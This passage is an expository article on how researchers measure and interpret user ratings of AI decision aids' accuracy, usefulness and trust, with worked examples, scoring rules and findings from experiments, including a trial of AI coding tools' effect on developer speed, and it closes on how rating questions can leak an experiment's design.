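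Researchers have long disagreed about how much it matters if ratings are treated as ordinary numbers. Some consider the methods that do this robust enough for a score that averages several related questions, and others don't. But Syiem and Velloso note that researchers largely agree a single question shouldn't be analysed this way, and accuracy ratings often come from a single question. If two large groups have similarly shaped distributions, the difference between their means will usually be in the right direction. However, Liddell and Kruschke warn that there is no sure way to detect the errors while treating the ratings as ordinary numbers.

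### What an ordinal model does

An ordinal model estimates the steps from the data. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, explain the most common kind, the cumulative model. It assumes that each person has an opinion somewhere on a continuous scale that researchers can't observe, and that thresholds divide this scale into the ratings. If the opinions follow a bell curve, the probability of rating $k$ is

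$$\Pr(Y = k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The symbols are as follows:

- $Y$ is the rating a person gives.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold between rating $k$ and the next one up. A five-point scale has four thresholds. Below rating 1 and above rating 5 the scale has no limit.
- $\mu$ is the average opinion in the group, and $\sigma$ is how widely opinions vary.
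- $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

For the sample spread around the middle, one can set the average opinion to 0 and the variation to 1. Since 22% of the people chose 1 or 2 and 60% chose 3 or lower, the thresholds on either side of rating 3 are at −0.77 and 0.25, the points with 22% and 60% of the curve below them. The other two are at −1.56 and 1.41. Rating 2 therefore covers about 0.8 units of opinion, rating 3 about 1.0 and rating 4 about 1.2. (These widths depend on the assumption of a bell curve.)

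If people in both samples use the same thresholds, the model's estimate of average opinion is nearly the same for each, but its estimate of the spread of opinions is a little more than twice as large for the split sample. The two means of 3.2 don't show this difference. A simpler version of the model that assumes equal variation in every group wouldn't show it either, so researchers who expect users to disagree should let $\sigma$ differ between groups.

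When 50 people answer one question, the number who chose each rating shows the split clearly without a model. A model is more useful when researchers compare several versions of an aid or collect many ratings from each person. It still can't convert a rating into a percentage, because its units measure opinion relative to how much people vary and are no more connected to the aid's accuracy than the original ratings were.

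### Why the same accuracy can be useful to one person and useless to another

Users who agree on an aid's accuracy may still have good reason to disagree about its usefulness. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. Always following it would help a user who is right 70% of the time alone, but it would make a user who is right 90% of the time less accurate. The aid can improve the second user's decisions only if she can tell when to follow it.

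The table shows what each user could gain or lose on 100 questions with two possible answers, assuming the aid's errors are independent of the user's.

| User's accuracy alone | User wrong, aid right | User right, aid wrong | Accuracy if she always follows | Accuracy if she always knows which to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24 | 14 | 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 80% | 96% |
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 80% | 98% |

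When the 90% accurate user and the aid disagree, she is right 18 times out of 26. More generally, let $p$ be the user's accuracy and $q$ the aid's. Suppose she switches to the aid's answer on a share $h$ of the questions where only the aid is right, and on a share $f$ of those where only she is right. Her final accuracy is

$$p + (1-p)\,q\,h - p\,(1-q)\,f$$

If the 90% accurate user switches to the aid's answer on six of the eight questions where only the aid is right, and on three of the 18 where only she is right, her accuracy rises to 93%. To gain anything, she must be more than 2.25 times as likely to switch when the aid is right as when it is wrong. The 70% accurate user gains even if she switches at random.

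Some real users are like the 90% accurate user. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 94 people a face-matching task with a real algorithm that was about 93% accurate. Thirty of the 94 people did better than the algorithm on a block of 48 pairs that they judged without its help. Luck probably accounts for some of these scores, but even a very accurate aid would evidently have been little help to a good part of the group.

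The Stall Catchers players differed even more. Inkpen and colleagues divided them into three groups by their accuracy without the assistant. With the 75% accurate assistant, the average of the weakest group rose from 51% to 67%, and that of the middle group from 68% to 74%. The strongest group stayed at 88%. (The next section takes up whether ratings reflect such gains.)

A user's skill also varies from question to question. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could consult an aid that they knew to be 70% accurate. The aid's advice is worth following when the dots are so confusing that the participant would otherwise guess, but not when the direction is obvious.

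An aid's value also depends on more than its overall accuracy. In the theoretical model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a less accurate aid can lead to better decisions if its confidence shows when it is right. Suppose an aid is right on 55 of 100 questions and is highly confident on exactly those 55. A user who is 60% accurate on both sets of questions can follow the aid when it is confident and answer the other 45 herself. She would get 27 of those 45 right, for a total of 82. If she always followed a 66% accurate aid with uninformative confidence, she would get 66 right.

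An aid's usefulness also doesn't depend only on its accuracy. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which 35 clinicians decided what treatment simulated trauma patients needed. The aid's recommendations were 75% accurate. Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even if it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found such conflicts "discomfiting". In about a third of the decisions for which the aid had a recommendation, the clinician moved on before it appeared, so its accuracy could not affect the decision.

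### When 3.2 supports "mixed usefulness"

Suppose 50 people all correctly believe an aid is 80% accurate. Thirty are less skilled than the aid and rate its usefulness 4. The other twenty are more skilled and rate it 2. The mean rating is 3.2, and in this case "mixed usefulness" is the right description.

A mean of 3.2 may indicate that the aid helped some users and not others, but that interpretation needs other evidence. The ratings might form two clusters, or differ between subgroups such as novices and experts. Participants' comments might also explain why only some found the aid helpful. If the ratings instead cluster near the middle and most participants say something like "hard to say", the mean reflects their uncertainty rather than mixed usefulness.

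The wording of the question also matters. If it was about accuracy, even a clear split in the ratings shows only that users disagreed about the aid's accuracy. Users who gave low ratings might still have found the aid useful, like the physician who valued wrong recommendations.

Ratings of an aid's usefulness can also vary with the question. In the Stall Catchers experiment, 54% of participants agreed that the assistant was helpful, but only 34% agreed that it had improved their ability to catch stalls, and 29% said they would use it if it were available. A player might find the assistant helpful because it confirmed her answers, but doubt that it had corrected any.

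### Asking for percentages and types of error

Researchers can measure how accurate users think an aid is by asking for a number they can check against its record: "Of the 40 recommendations you saw, how many were correct?" This wording also makes clear which cases the question covers. A user asked how accurate the aid is "overall" may instead consider how it would do on cases she hasn't seen.

A single percentage can still leave out important differences. Inkpen and colleagues tested three versions of their assistant, all 75% accurate, each with different participants. In each stage with the assistant, 20 vessels were flowing and 20 had stalled.

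| Version | Errors on flowing vessels | Errors on stalled vessels | Mean rating after the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3.35 |
| Tended to answer "flowing" | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 3.31 |
| Tended to answer "stalled" | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3.29 |

The versions received almost identical ratings, as they should if ratings reflect accuracy. But the versions would suit different users. Participants were already better at recognizing flowing vessels than stalled ones, so the version that rarely missed a stall made up for their weakness.

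Asking users how many of the 20 stalled vessels the assistant got right, and then how many of the flowing ones, would bring out this difference. The answers would also show whether users had noticed the pattern. Most users had not noticed it. Whichever version they used, a majority thought the assistant made equal numbers of errors on the two kinds of vessel. Only nine of the 33 people who answered after using one of the lopsided versions correctly named the kind on which it made more errors.

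Asking users about their own accuracy as well as the aid's can help. Carragher and colleagues did this in the face-matching research and used the difference between the two estimates as a score. A user who estimates that the aid is 80% accurate has a clear reason to find it useless if she puts her own accuracy at 90%, but not if she puts it at 60%.

### Paying for accurate estimates

Participants may give a careless or polite answer if it has no consequences for them. Researchers can pay them according to how good their estimates are, but the payment rule must let participants expect to earn the most by reporting what they actually believe.

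Suppose a participant estimates the probability $r$ that a particular recommendation is right. A quadratic score pays her

$$1 - (r - o)^2$$

dollars, where $o$ is 1 if the recommendation turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. If she says 80%, she gets 1 − 0.04 = 96 cents when it is right and 1 − 0.64 = 36 cents when it is wrong. If she really believes that the chance is 80%, she expects to earn 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 36 = 84 cents.

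If she exaggerates and says 100%, she gets a dollar when the recommendation is right and nothing when it is wrong, so she expects 80 cents. If she plays safe and says 50%, she gets 75 cents either way. In general, if she believes the probability is $b$, her expected payment is

$$1 - b(1-b) - (r-b)^2$$

Only the last term depends on her answer, and it is smallest when she reports exactly what she believes.

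Under a simpler rule, she could expect to earn more by exaggerating her confidence. Suppose researchers started with a dollar and deducted a cent for every percentage point between her estimate and the outcome. If she believed a recommendation was 80% likely to be right, she would expect 68 cents for saying 80% and 80 cents for saying 100%. She would do best to claim certainty about any recommendation she thought more likely right than wrong.

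Giving a prize only to the best estimators, as the researchers did in the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, can also distort answers. A participant who expects most people to say about 70% may have a better chance of winning by giving a different number.

The quadratic score penalizes small exaggerations very little. A participant who believes 80% but says 90% loses one cent on average. Researchers may therefore need to pay more or explain plainly that honest answers earn the most. Paying participants also doesn't give them information they lack.

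### Asking about usefulness separately

Several studies already measure usefulness separately. Kokje and colleagues had participants rate "AI usefulness" from 1 to 10 after each block of faces. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated a tool's summary of a patient's notes on separate five-point scales for accuracy and usefulness. A summary could be accurate but contain nothing the psychiatrist needed.

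Answers to more concrete questions are easier to interpret. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* asked participants after each round whether they had won points by changing their guess to suit the AI, lost points by changing it, or left it unchanged. Researchers can compare these answers with what happened in the round.

*Beyond Predictions* asked participants what percentage of their bonus they would give up to receive the AI's suggestions if they did the task again. If the bonus is proportional to the number of correct decisions, the 70% accurate user who improves to 80% with the aid could give up as much as 12.5% of her bonus without losing money. The 90% accurate user who can't tell when the aid is right should offer nothing, unless it saves her effort. But the question was hypothetical, so participants could name a generous figure without losing any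 money.

Studies can also measure how users' opinions change. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports the mean and standard deviation of perceived accuracy before and after use. Among the 18 people who saw the AI's confidence, the mean rose from 5.00 to 5.67 (on a scale with more than five points) and the standard deviation fell from 1.29 to 0.75. The smaller standard deviation suggests that they also came to agree more about the AI, which the means alone would not show. Trust, which was measured with a separate question, fell slightly in the same group, though not significantly.

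### Using validated trust questionnaires

A question about an aid's accuracy has a correct answer, so one well-worded question can be enough to measure what a user believes about it. Trust is an attitude with no correct answer, so researchers measure it with several related questions. They also need to validate these questions, which means collecting evidence that they measure trust.

Researchers often write their own questions, or adapt a questionnaire about automation by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", a change that may affect how people answer. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reviewed 1,156 articles that measured trust in AI and argue that findings are hard to compare because researchers understand trust differently.

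Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used trust questionnaire, which was developed for automation in 2000. It has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Its developers treated these as opposite ends of one scale, and many researchers therefore reverse the distrust answers and average all 12 items. But when 1,485 people observed trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rated them, the answers fitted a single scale poorly and fitted separate scales for trust and distrust much better.

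A single average can hide a mix of trust and distrust. On a five-point version of the questionnaire, a user who answers 4 to every item reports both fairly high trust and fairly high distrust, perhaps because the aid is usually excellent but occasionally makes an alarming mistake. Reversing the five distrust items turns those 4s into 2s, so her average is (7 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 12, or about 3.2.

Another user answers 3 to every item except two of the trust items, to which she answers 4. Her average is also 3.2, although she has no strong feelings about the aid either way. Separate scores for trust and distrust would distinguish the two users. The first would score 4.0 on both, while the second would score 3.3 on trust and 3.0 on distrust.

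## Do accuracy ratings predict whether the aid helped?

Accuracy ratings only weakly predict how much an aid helps, meaning how much better people do with it than without it. For some aids, a higher rating could even go with a smaller benefit. A higher rating indicates a larger benefit only if users who rate the aid higher also follow it more, and following it more improves their decisions. Researchers can test these two conditions separately or compare ratings directly with measured benefit.

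### From ratings to reliance

People who think less of an aid tend to overrule it more. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Beside each account, they saw a supposed AI's judgement on a slider from "deceptive" to "truthful", and they answered on an identical slider. At the end, they rated who had performed better, from 1 (the algorithm) to 10 (themselves). Participants who rated themselves higher tended to give answers further from the AI's, with a correlation of 0.34.

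Some of this correlation may come from combining two groups, one using an AI that was right 54% of the time and the other using an AI that was right 89% of the time. The first group rated its AI lower and followed it less, which would produce a correlation even if ratings predicted nothing within either group. Participants also gave their ratings last, so they may have based them on how often they had disagreed with the AI.

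Advice can also earn much higher ratings without changing what people do. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They knew that if they won, the researchers would carry out their decision. Before deciding, some participants discussed the split with a language model, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion.

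Participants rated the model's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 on average, and the human advisors' at 4.35. They also found the model's advice more convincing and said it had changed their minds more. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was significant.

The advice itself may explain this. When advisors named an amount, the models suggested £36.70 on average and the people £35.90. A participant could find the model far more convincing and still end up giving the same amount. (The evidence that the advice had no effect is fairly weak, though. The data were only 2.4 times as likely if the model's advice made no difference, compared with no advice, as if it made one.)

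No split of the prize is objectively correct, so these results can't show whether anybody decided better. They concern only how ratings relate to behaviour. Behaviour can also differ when ratings don't. For example, people without outcome feedback rated advisors of different accuracy alike but followed the more accurate ones somewhat more.

### From reliance to better decisions

Whether it pays to follow an aid more depends on who is more accurate. Let $p$ be the user's accuracy alone and $q$ the aid's. Suppose that when they disagree, she switches to the aid's answer on a share $s$ of the questions, without being able to tell who is right. Her accuracy then changes by

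$$s\,(q - p)$$

Questions that she and the aid both get right count equally towards $p$ and $q$. The share of questions that only the aid gets right therefore exceeds the share that only she gets right by $q - p$. This holds even if she and the aid tend to make the same mistakes.

A positive correlation between accuracy ratings and benefit may show only that the aid was more accurate than its users. If people who rate an aid highly also follow it more, higher ratings will be associated with larger benefits when the aid is more accurate than they are, and with larger losses when it is less accurate. For example, a user who is right 82% of the time gains 1.3 percentage points in accuracy by switching to a 95% accurate aid's answer in an extra tenth of their disagreements. If the aid is 70% accurate, she loses 1.2 points.

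In the lie-detection experiment, participants with the 89% accurate AI would have done better to copy it. Their answers had an AUC of 0.76 (here, the chance that a true account is scored as more truthful than a false one), while the AI's own answers had an AUC of 0.90. Overruling the 54% accurate AI did no detectable harm. Participants' answers had an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the AI's.

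### What it costs to follow a good aid too little

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this loss of accuracy in percentage points. It uses data from 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions alone, saw a language model's response and then answered again. With this help, their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

In their model, a user weighs her own evidence against the aid's. In the simplest case, where everything the aid knows is new to her, she decides by the sign of

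$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A$$

Here $\ell_H$ is her own evidence for one of two answers and $\ell_A$ is the aid's, both as log-odds, the logarithmic scale from the dot-colour model. A negative value favours the other answer. The weight $\beta$ is 1 if she takes the aid's evidence at face value and less than 1 if she discounts it. Workers gave no ratings. Kong and colleagues infer the weight from what workers did and call it trust, but in the terms used here it measures reliance.

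They estimated $\beta$ at 0.285, just over a quarter of the full weight. Suppose a user who gives the aid this weight is 70% sure of her answer, and an aid that is 90% likely to be right gives the other answer. At full weight, the combined evidence gives the aid's answer a 79% chance of being right. At a weight of 0.285, that chance seems to her to be only 44%, so she keeps her own answer. She will keep it against this aid whenever she is more than about 65% sure.

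Giving the aid's advice a low weight reduced accuracy less than this might suggest, because the weight matters only when it changes the final answer. Kong and colleagues simulated a worker who, in each disagreement, picked whichever answer was more likely to be right. The simulated worker followed the model GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for real workers. Its accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 85.1% for real workers and 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the simulated worker was 1.4 points less accurate than the real ones, who could read and judge the model's reasoning.

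Poor judgement accounts for only part of the 2.6 points. The simulation used each model's accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at the same question, but the workers saw only one response. Some of the apparent undertrust may be a reasonable reaction to not knowing how reliable that response was.

Discounting an aid can even protect people. If the aid relies on evidence that the user already has, and she treats its answer as independent confirmation, she counts that evidence twice. In the model, a weak enough aid makes her less accurate than she would be alone if the overlap (the share of the aid's evidence that she already has) exceeds $1 - \beta/2$, which is 50% at full weight ($\beta = 1$) and 75% at half weight ($\beta = 0.5$). The workers needed little of this protection, since the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

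### Do people who rate an aid higher gain more from it?

The Stall Catchers players described earlier gained between 0 and 16 points from the same assistant. In the face-matching study, Carragher and colleagues measured participants' accuracy with and without the aid and asked for ratings in between, which allows a direct test of whether ratings predict such differences between people.

On average, the 160 participants got 82.2% of pairs right alone and 91.3% with the system, a gain of about 9 points. They would have scored 95% by accepting all of the system's decisions. By the formula above, someone who switched answers in a random 71% of disagreements would gain about as much as the participants did.

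People who did well alone had little room to improve, so Carragher and colleagues also expressed each gain as a share of the errors made in the unaided block. Going from 26 to 33 correct out of 40 counts as half of the possible improvement, and so does going from 36 to 38. The table shows how both measures correlated with what participants said before using the system.

| Answer before using the system | Correlation with gain in points | Correlation with share of possible improvement |
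|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Estimated accuracy of the system | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Trust in the system minus confidence in oneself | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Estimated accuracy of the system minus own | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The first two correlations with the gain in points are too small to be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 is significant but weak. In a randomly chosen pair of participants, the one who gave the system the higher estimate would have improved more about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

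The relationship is weak partly because improvement was measured on only 40 pairs per block. With so few pairs, luck could account for as much as two-thirds of the variation in participants' gains in points. If it did, even a perfect forecast of each person's true benefit would correlate with the measured gain at only about 0.6.

Participants' comparisons of the system with themselves predicted their gains in points better than their ratings of the system alone. Comparisons should predict gains better because the benefit depends on $q - p$, while a rating of the system concerns only $q$. But participants judged $p$ poorly. On average, they estimated their accuracy in the unaided block at 64%, which was 18 percentage points too low, and their estimates correlated only weakly with their actual scores (0.18). The comparisons may have predicted gains mainly because people with little confidence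 in themselves were more willing to accept the system's answers.

Participants also overestimated how much the system would help because they misjudged their own accuracy. They predicted that they would be 81.5% accurate with the system, 17 points above their estimate for the unaided block, but they gained only 9 points. They had underestimated the system and their own aided accuracy, but they had underestimated their unaided accuracy even more.

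### Ratings after use, and what caused the gains

Participants' average trust in the system rose slightly after they had used it, from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Of the 130 who had trusted it to help them, only six later said that it had not. Carragher and colleagues report no new estimates of the system's accuracy from this experiment, only participants' new estimates of their own accuracy without it (69% on average, up from 64%). In an earlier experiment, 101 people estimated both the system's accuracy and their own, but only at the end. Their actual accuracy had improved from 76% to 85% with a 97.6% accurate system. The difference between their two estimates correlated with improvement at 0.23, about the same as when people gave their estimates beforehand. Using the system without feedback does not seem to have made people's ratings a much better guide to how much it helped them.

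These correlations don't show that trust caused the gains, because nobody assigned participants to trust or distrust the system. People who read the instructions carefully may have been more likely both to repeat the 95% figure and to work carefully on the faces. In the earlier experiment, accepting the system's answers could have led participants to rate it highly, because those who often accepted its answers would have seen few disagreements with it.

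Trust seems to have had some effect, though not always a helpful one. Participants who trusted the system accepted more of its two errors than those who didn't, although the two groups had been equally good at such pairs without its help. Trusting participants still gained more overall (a median of 10 points, against 6.25) because the system was right on the other 38 pairs. Researchers could measure how much trust itself contributes by randomly assigning people to hear different things about the same aid and comparing their gains.

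### Do ratings show which advice or which design helped?

Ratings might show which recommendations were useful even if they are poor predictors of which people benefit. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. For each puzzle, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. They also rated the advice's usefulness from 1 to 4. The AI was right on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 26% for people working alone in a pilot study.

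On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence was a good guide because the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on these puzzles. On seven others, the AI's confidence was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The average usefulness ratings were 2.21 for the first group and 2.09 for the second, a statistically significant difference but a very small one compared with the difference in accuracy gains.

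The confidence label affected ratings about five times as much as whether the advice was helpful or misleading. Participants gave high-confidence advice an average rating of 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The helpful and misleading sets both mixed confident and hesitant advice, so someone who rated only how sure the AI sounded would give them similar scores. This helps explain why the two sets' average ratings were so close.

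The size of the gap in benefit is less certain than it appears from the figures. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the two sets contained different puzzles, which may account for some of the gap. Wrong advice also had little benefit to offer, even when it was accurately labelled.

Ratings can also mislead developers who are choosing between two designs. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people to judge from photographs whether meals were above a certain fat content, with advice from a simulated AI that was 75% accurate. The AI explained half its answers by showing similar meals and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognized. Participants trusted and preferred the ingredient lists, but they were better at catching the AI's errors when they saw similar meals.

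### When people felt faster but were slower

In the studies so far, ratings were too high, too low or too coarse. In a 2025 trial of AI coding tools, developers believed on average that AI had sped them up, when it had slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

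| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The measured figure is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, but even the lower end is far from what the developers believed. Outside experts were further off than the developers, with economics experts predicting 39% less time and machine learning experts predicting 38% less.

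The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with AI and without it. They could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would change the time those tasks took.

This mistake is easy to make because a developer does each task only once. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, she had to estimate how long it would have taken without it. The trial's average implies 100 minutes, but a developer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% must have imagined about 149. Similarly, a user of a decision aid who learns the correct answer may still not know what she would have decided alone, unless she wrote down her own decision before seeing the aid's.

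The trial shows that people can be wrong about whether a tool helped them, even after many hours of using it. It isn't evidence about accuracy ratings in particular, because it measured time rather than accuracy, and coding tools do much more than recommend an answer.

They also describe the tools of early 2025. In a second experiment, which began that August, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because many developers left out the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out some tasks to avoid doing them without AI.

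More recent estimates of the benefit are larger but rest on weaker methods. METR (2026) used records of seven employees' work with a coding agent in January 2026 to estimate that the agent sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the true benefit, since people may choose different tasks when they have AI. In a METR (2026) survey that spring, respondents reported that AI had made them three times as fast (the median answer) and had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

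So the developers' belief that AI makes them faster may well have become true. But their answers couldn't have shown when it did, because they also reported saving time in 2025.

### What ratings can show that performance scores miss

The same developers also provide the best argument for asking users what they think, because task times don't measure effort or preference. Some said the work took less effort with AI, and many kept using the coding tool after the trial. A person can reasonably accept a slower method that is less tiring, and the trial paid by the hour, so slower work did not cost the developers money. By the time of the second experiment, some developers were unwilling to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

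Users' opinions also matter because an aid can help only those who use it. In most experiments, the recommendation appears whether or not participants want it, but outside the laboratory people can switch an aid off or ignore it. Suppose one aid improves accuracy by 10 percentage points when people use it, but they use it for only 30% of their decisions. Another improves accuracy by 6 points, and they use it for 80%. The first raises their overall accuracy by 3 points and the second by 4.8. Buçinca and colleagues found that ratings of trust and preference did not predict performance in their experiment, but they accept that these ratings may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an aid.

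This defence applies best to questions about effort, frustration and willingness to use the aid again. An accuracy rating may reflect these feelings too, but a researcher who sees only the rating can't tell whether a low score means the aid was often wrong or that it was tiresome to use.

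## Why can asking for ratings during an experiment reveal its design?

Participants learn something about an experiment from its questions. Someone who has to rate an aid's accuracy after 20 cases learns that the researchers are interested in its accuracy, and she can act on that knowledge in every later case. If she is asked after the last case, she learns the same thing too late to change any decision. *Design leakage* here means that participants work out from the procedure what an experiment is testing while they are still producing its data.

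### How the design leaks

Suppose a participant makes 60 decisions with an aid, in three blocks of 20. The aid is right 90% of the time in the first block and 60% in the other two. The researchers haven't told her that its accuracy will drop, because they want to see whether she will then follow it less. After each block, she rates the aid's accuracy.

Before the first rating, a participant may assume that the experiment is about her own skill. Once she is asked to rate the aid, she knows the experiment is at least partly about the aid. When she is asked the same question after the next block, she may reason that the researchers would have little reason to repeat it unless the answer could have changed. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) makes the same point about experiments in general: people who take a test twice, with a treatment in between, realise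 that the researchers expect a change.

The wording of a rating question can reveal more of the design. Asking how often an aid missed a tumour, rather than how accurate it was, gives participants a specific error to look for. In the Stall Catchers experiment, after participants had practised with the assistant and before they began the test stage, Inkpen and colleagues asked them whether it was making more false alarms, missing more stalls, or making equal numbers of both errors. Participants therefore began the test having just thought about the exact feature that distinguished the three versions of the assistant. All participants were asked this question, although only two of the versions made one type of error more often than the other.

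Once she knows what to watch for, the participant may check the advice more closely. She may also want her actions to fit her answers. After rating the aid at 60%, she might feel awkward accepting nearly all its recommendations, and she might keep her next rating close to 60% to avoid seeming fickle. If many participants do this, ratings and reliance will be more strongly correlated than they are among people who never have to give a rating. In either case, her later decisions show how people use an aid when they are looking out for its errors, but the researchers wanted to know how people use it when nobody has drawn their attention to its accuracy.

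Closer checking makes a difference only if participants can find something, such as a change in the aid's accuracy. Holland and colleagues' participants judged blue and orange squares without feedback, so even a very suspicious participant would have had trouble spotting such a change. They rated their trust 30 times, and their ratings still did not follow the aid's accuracy.

### Why it is worse when one person sees several versions

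Being asked to rate an aid's accuracy can show participants that accuracy matters in the experiment. If they use several versions of the aid rather than a single, unchanging one, they can also learn that the versions differ. Researchers usually ask for a rating at the end of each version, so the questions show participants when the version changes. Each rating also gives them a figure to compare the next version with.

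Randomising the order of the versions spreads this problem evenly across them but does not remove it, because every participant has answered an accuracy question before reaching their second aid. Decisions made before the first question are unaffected, so researchers can compare the versions using only each participant's first block. They then lose much of the precision gained by showing each person several versions.

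In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) gave each participant only one version of their system, so that experience with an earlier version could not bias the ratings of a later one. The letter-recognition experiment by Stites and colleagues, by contrast, collected a rating after each of four blocks. Its participants only watched the model, so the questions could not distort how much they relied on it, but could still have encouraged them to look for differences.

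### Measuring the leak

Researchers can measure how much a question affects participants' behavior by asking it of a random half of them. Suppose 200 people use a good aid for one block and then, without warning, a worse one. At the end of the first block, 100 of them rate the aid's accuracy and the other 100 continue without rating it. The made-up figures below show how often each group follows the aid's recommendations.

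| Group | Good aid | Worse aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | 72% | 66% | −6 points |
| Rating after the first block | 70% | 52% | −18 points |

Nobody had seen the question during the first block, so the 2-point difference there is due to chance. Comparing the changes removes it:

$$\text{effect of asking} = (52 - 70) - (66 - 72) = -12 \text{ points}$$

Among people who rated the aid, asking for the rating accounts for 12 points of the 18-point fall, and the worse aid alone accounts for the other 6. If the researchers had asked everyone, they would have concluded that users respond strongly when an aid gets worse, even though people who simply use the aid respond a third as much.

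The question may have produced the 12 points by making people warier of any aid or by helping them notice that this one had become worse. To separate these effects, the researchers would need two more groups whose aid stays good, with only one group asked the question. If reliance held steady in the group that wasn't asked and fell by 5 points in the group that was, general wariness would account for 5 of the 12 points and the combination of the question and the worse aid for the other 7.

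Lower reliance might also make decisions better or worse. Suppose every case has two possible answers and the worse aid is right on 60 of 100. People who didn't rate it follow 66 recommendations, and if they can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones, about 40 of those are right and 26 wrong. They also reject about 14 wrong ones, so they decide about 54 cases correctly. People who rated the aid reject another 14 recommendations. Their number of correct decisions rises to about 68 if all 14 are wrong, but falls to about 50 if they reject right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people follow right and wrong recommendations.

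A 12-point effect is easy to detect with 200 people. If individual changes in reliance have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error is between 5 and 6 points. But researchers would need about 390 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect.

### Has anyone tested this?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some people to rate an aid's accuracy partway through and others not to, then compared how the two groups used the aid. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) comes closest, with a check on trust ratings. Participants answered 30 science questions with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, and learned the correct answer after each question. Some also reported their trust in the AI after every question, and others did not.

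Reporting trust made little difference to how often participants followed the AI. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants who reported trust switched to its answer 49% of the time, and those who didn't switched 50% of the time. The first group accepted 35% of the AI's wrong answers, and the second accepted 37%.

This is mildly reassuring, but it falls well short of ruling out an effect. The groups had about 30 people each, and given the accuracy rates, each person would have disagreed with the AI on roughly 13 questions. A difference of seven points in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The experiment also included no deliberate change in the AI's accuracy partway through, so participants had no hidden change to discover. And because they saw the correct answer every time, they hardly needed a rating question to make them notice errors.

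The other evidence is less direct. It concerns two ways a question could change behaviour. Participants may try to give the researchers the result they want, or the question may change how participants do the task even if they aren't trying to please anyone.

### Trying to please the researchers

Orne noticed that people will do a great deal for an experimenter. Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour wanted to know why, while others he asked to do them for an experiment wanted to know where. A colleague also gave people about 2,000 sheets of sums, with 224 additions on each, and told them to keep working until he returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group, but they led Orne to suggest that participants want to be useful and so look for the purpose of a study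 and try to support it. He called the cues that convey this purpose demand characteristics.

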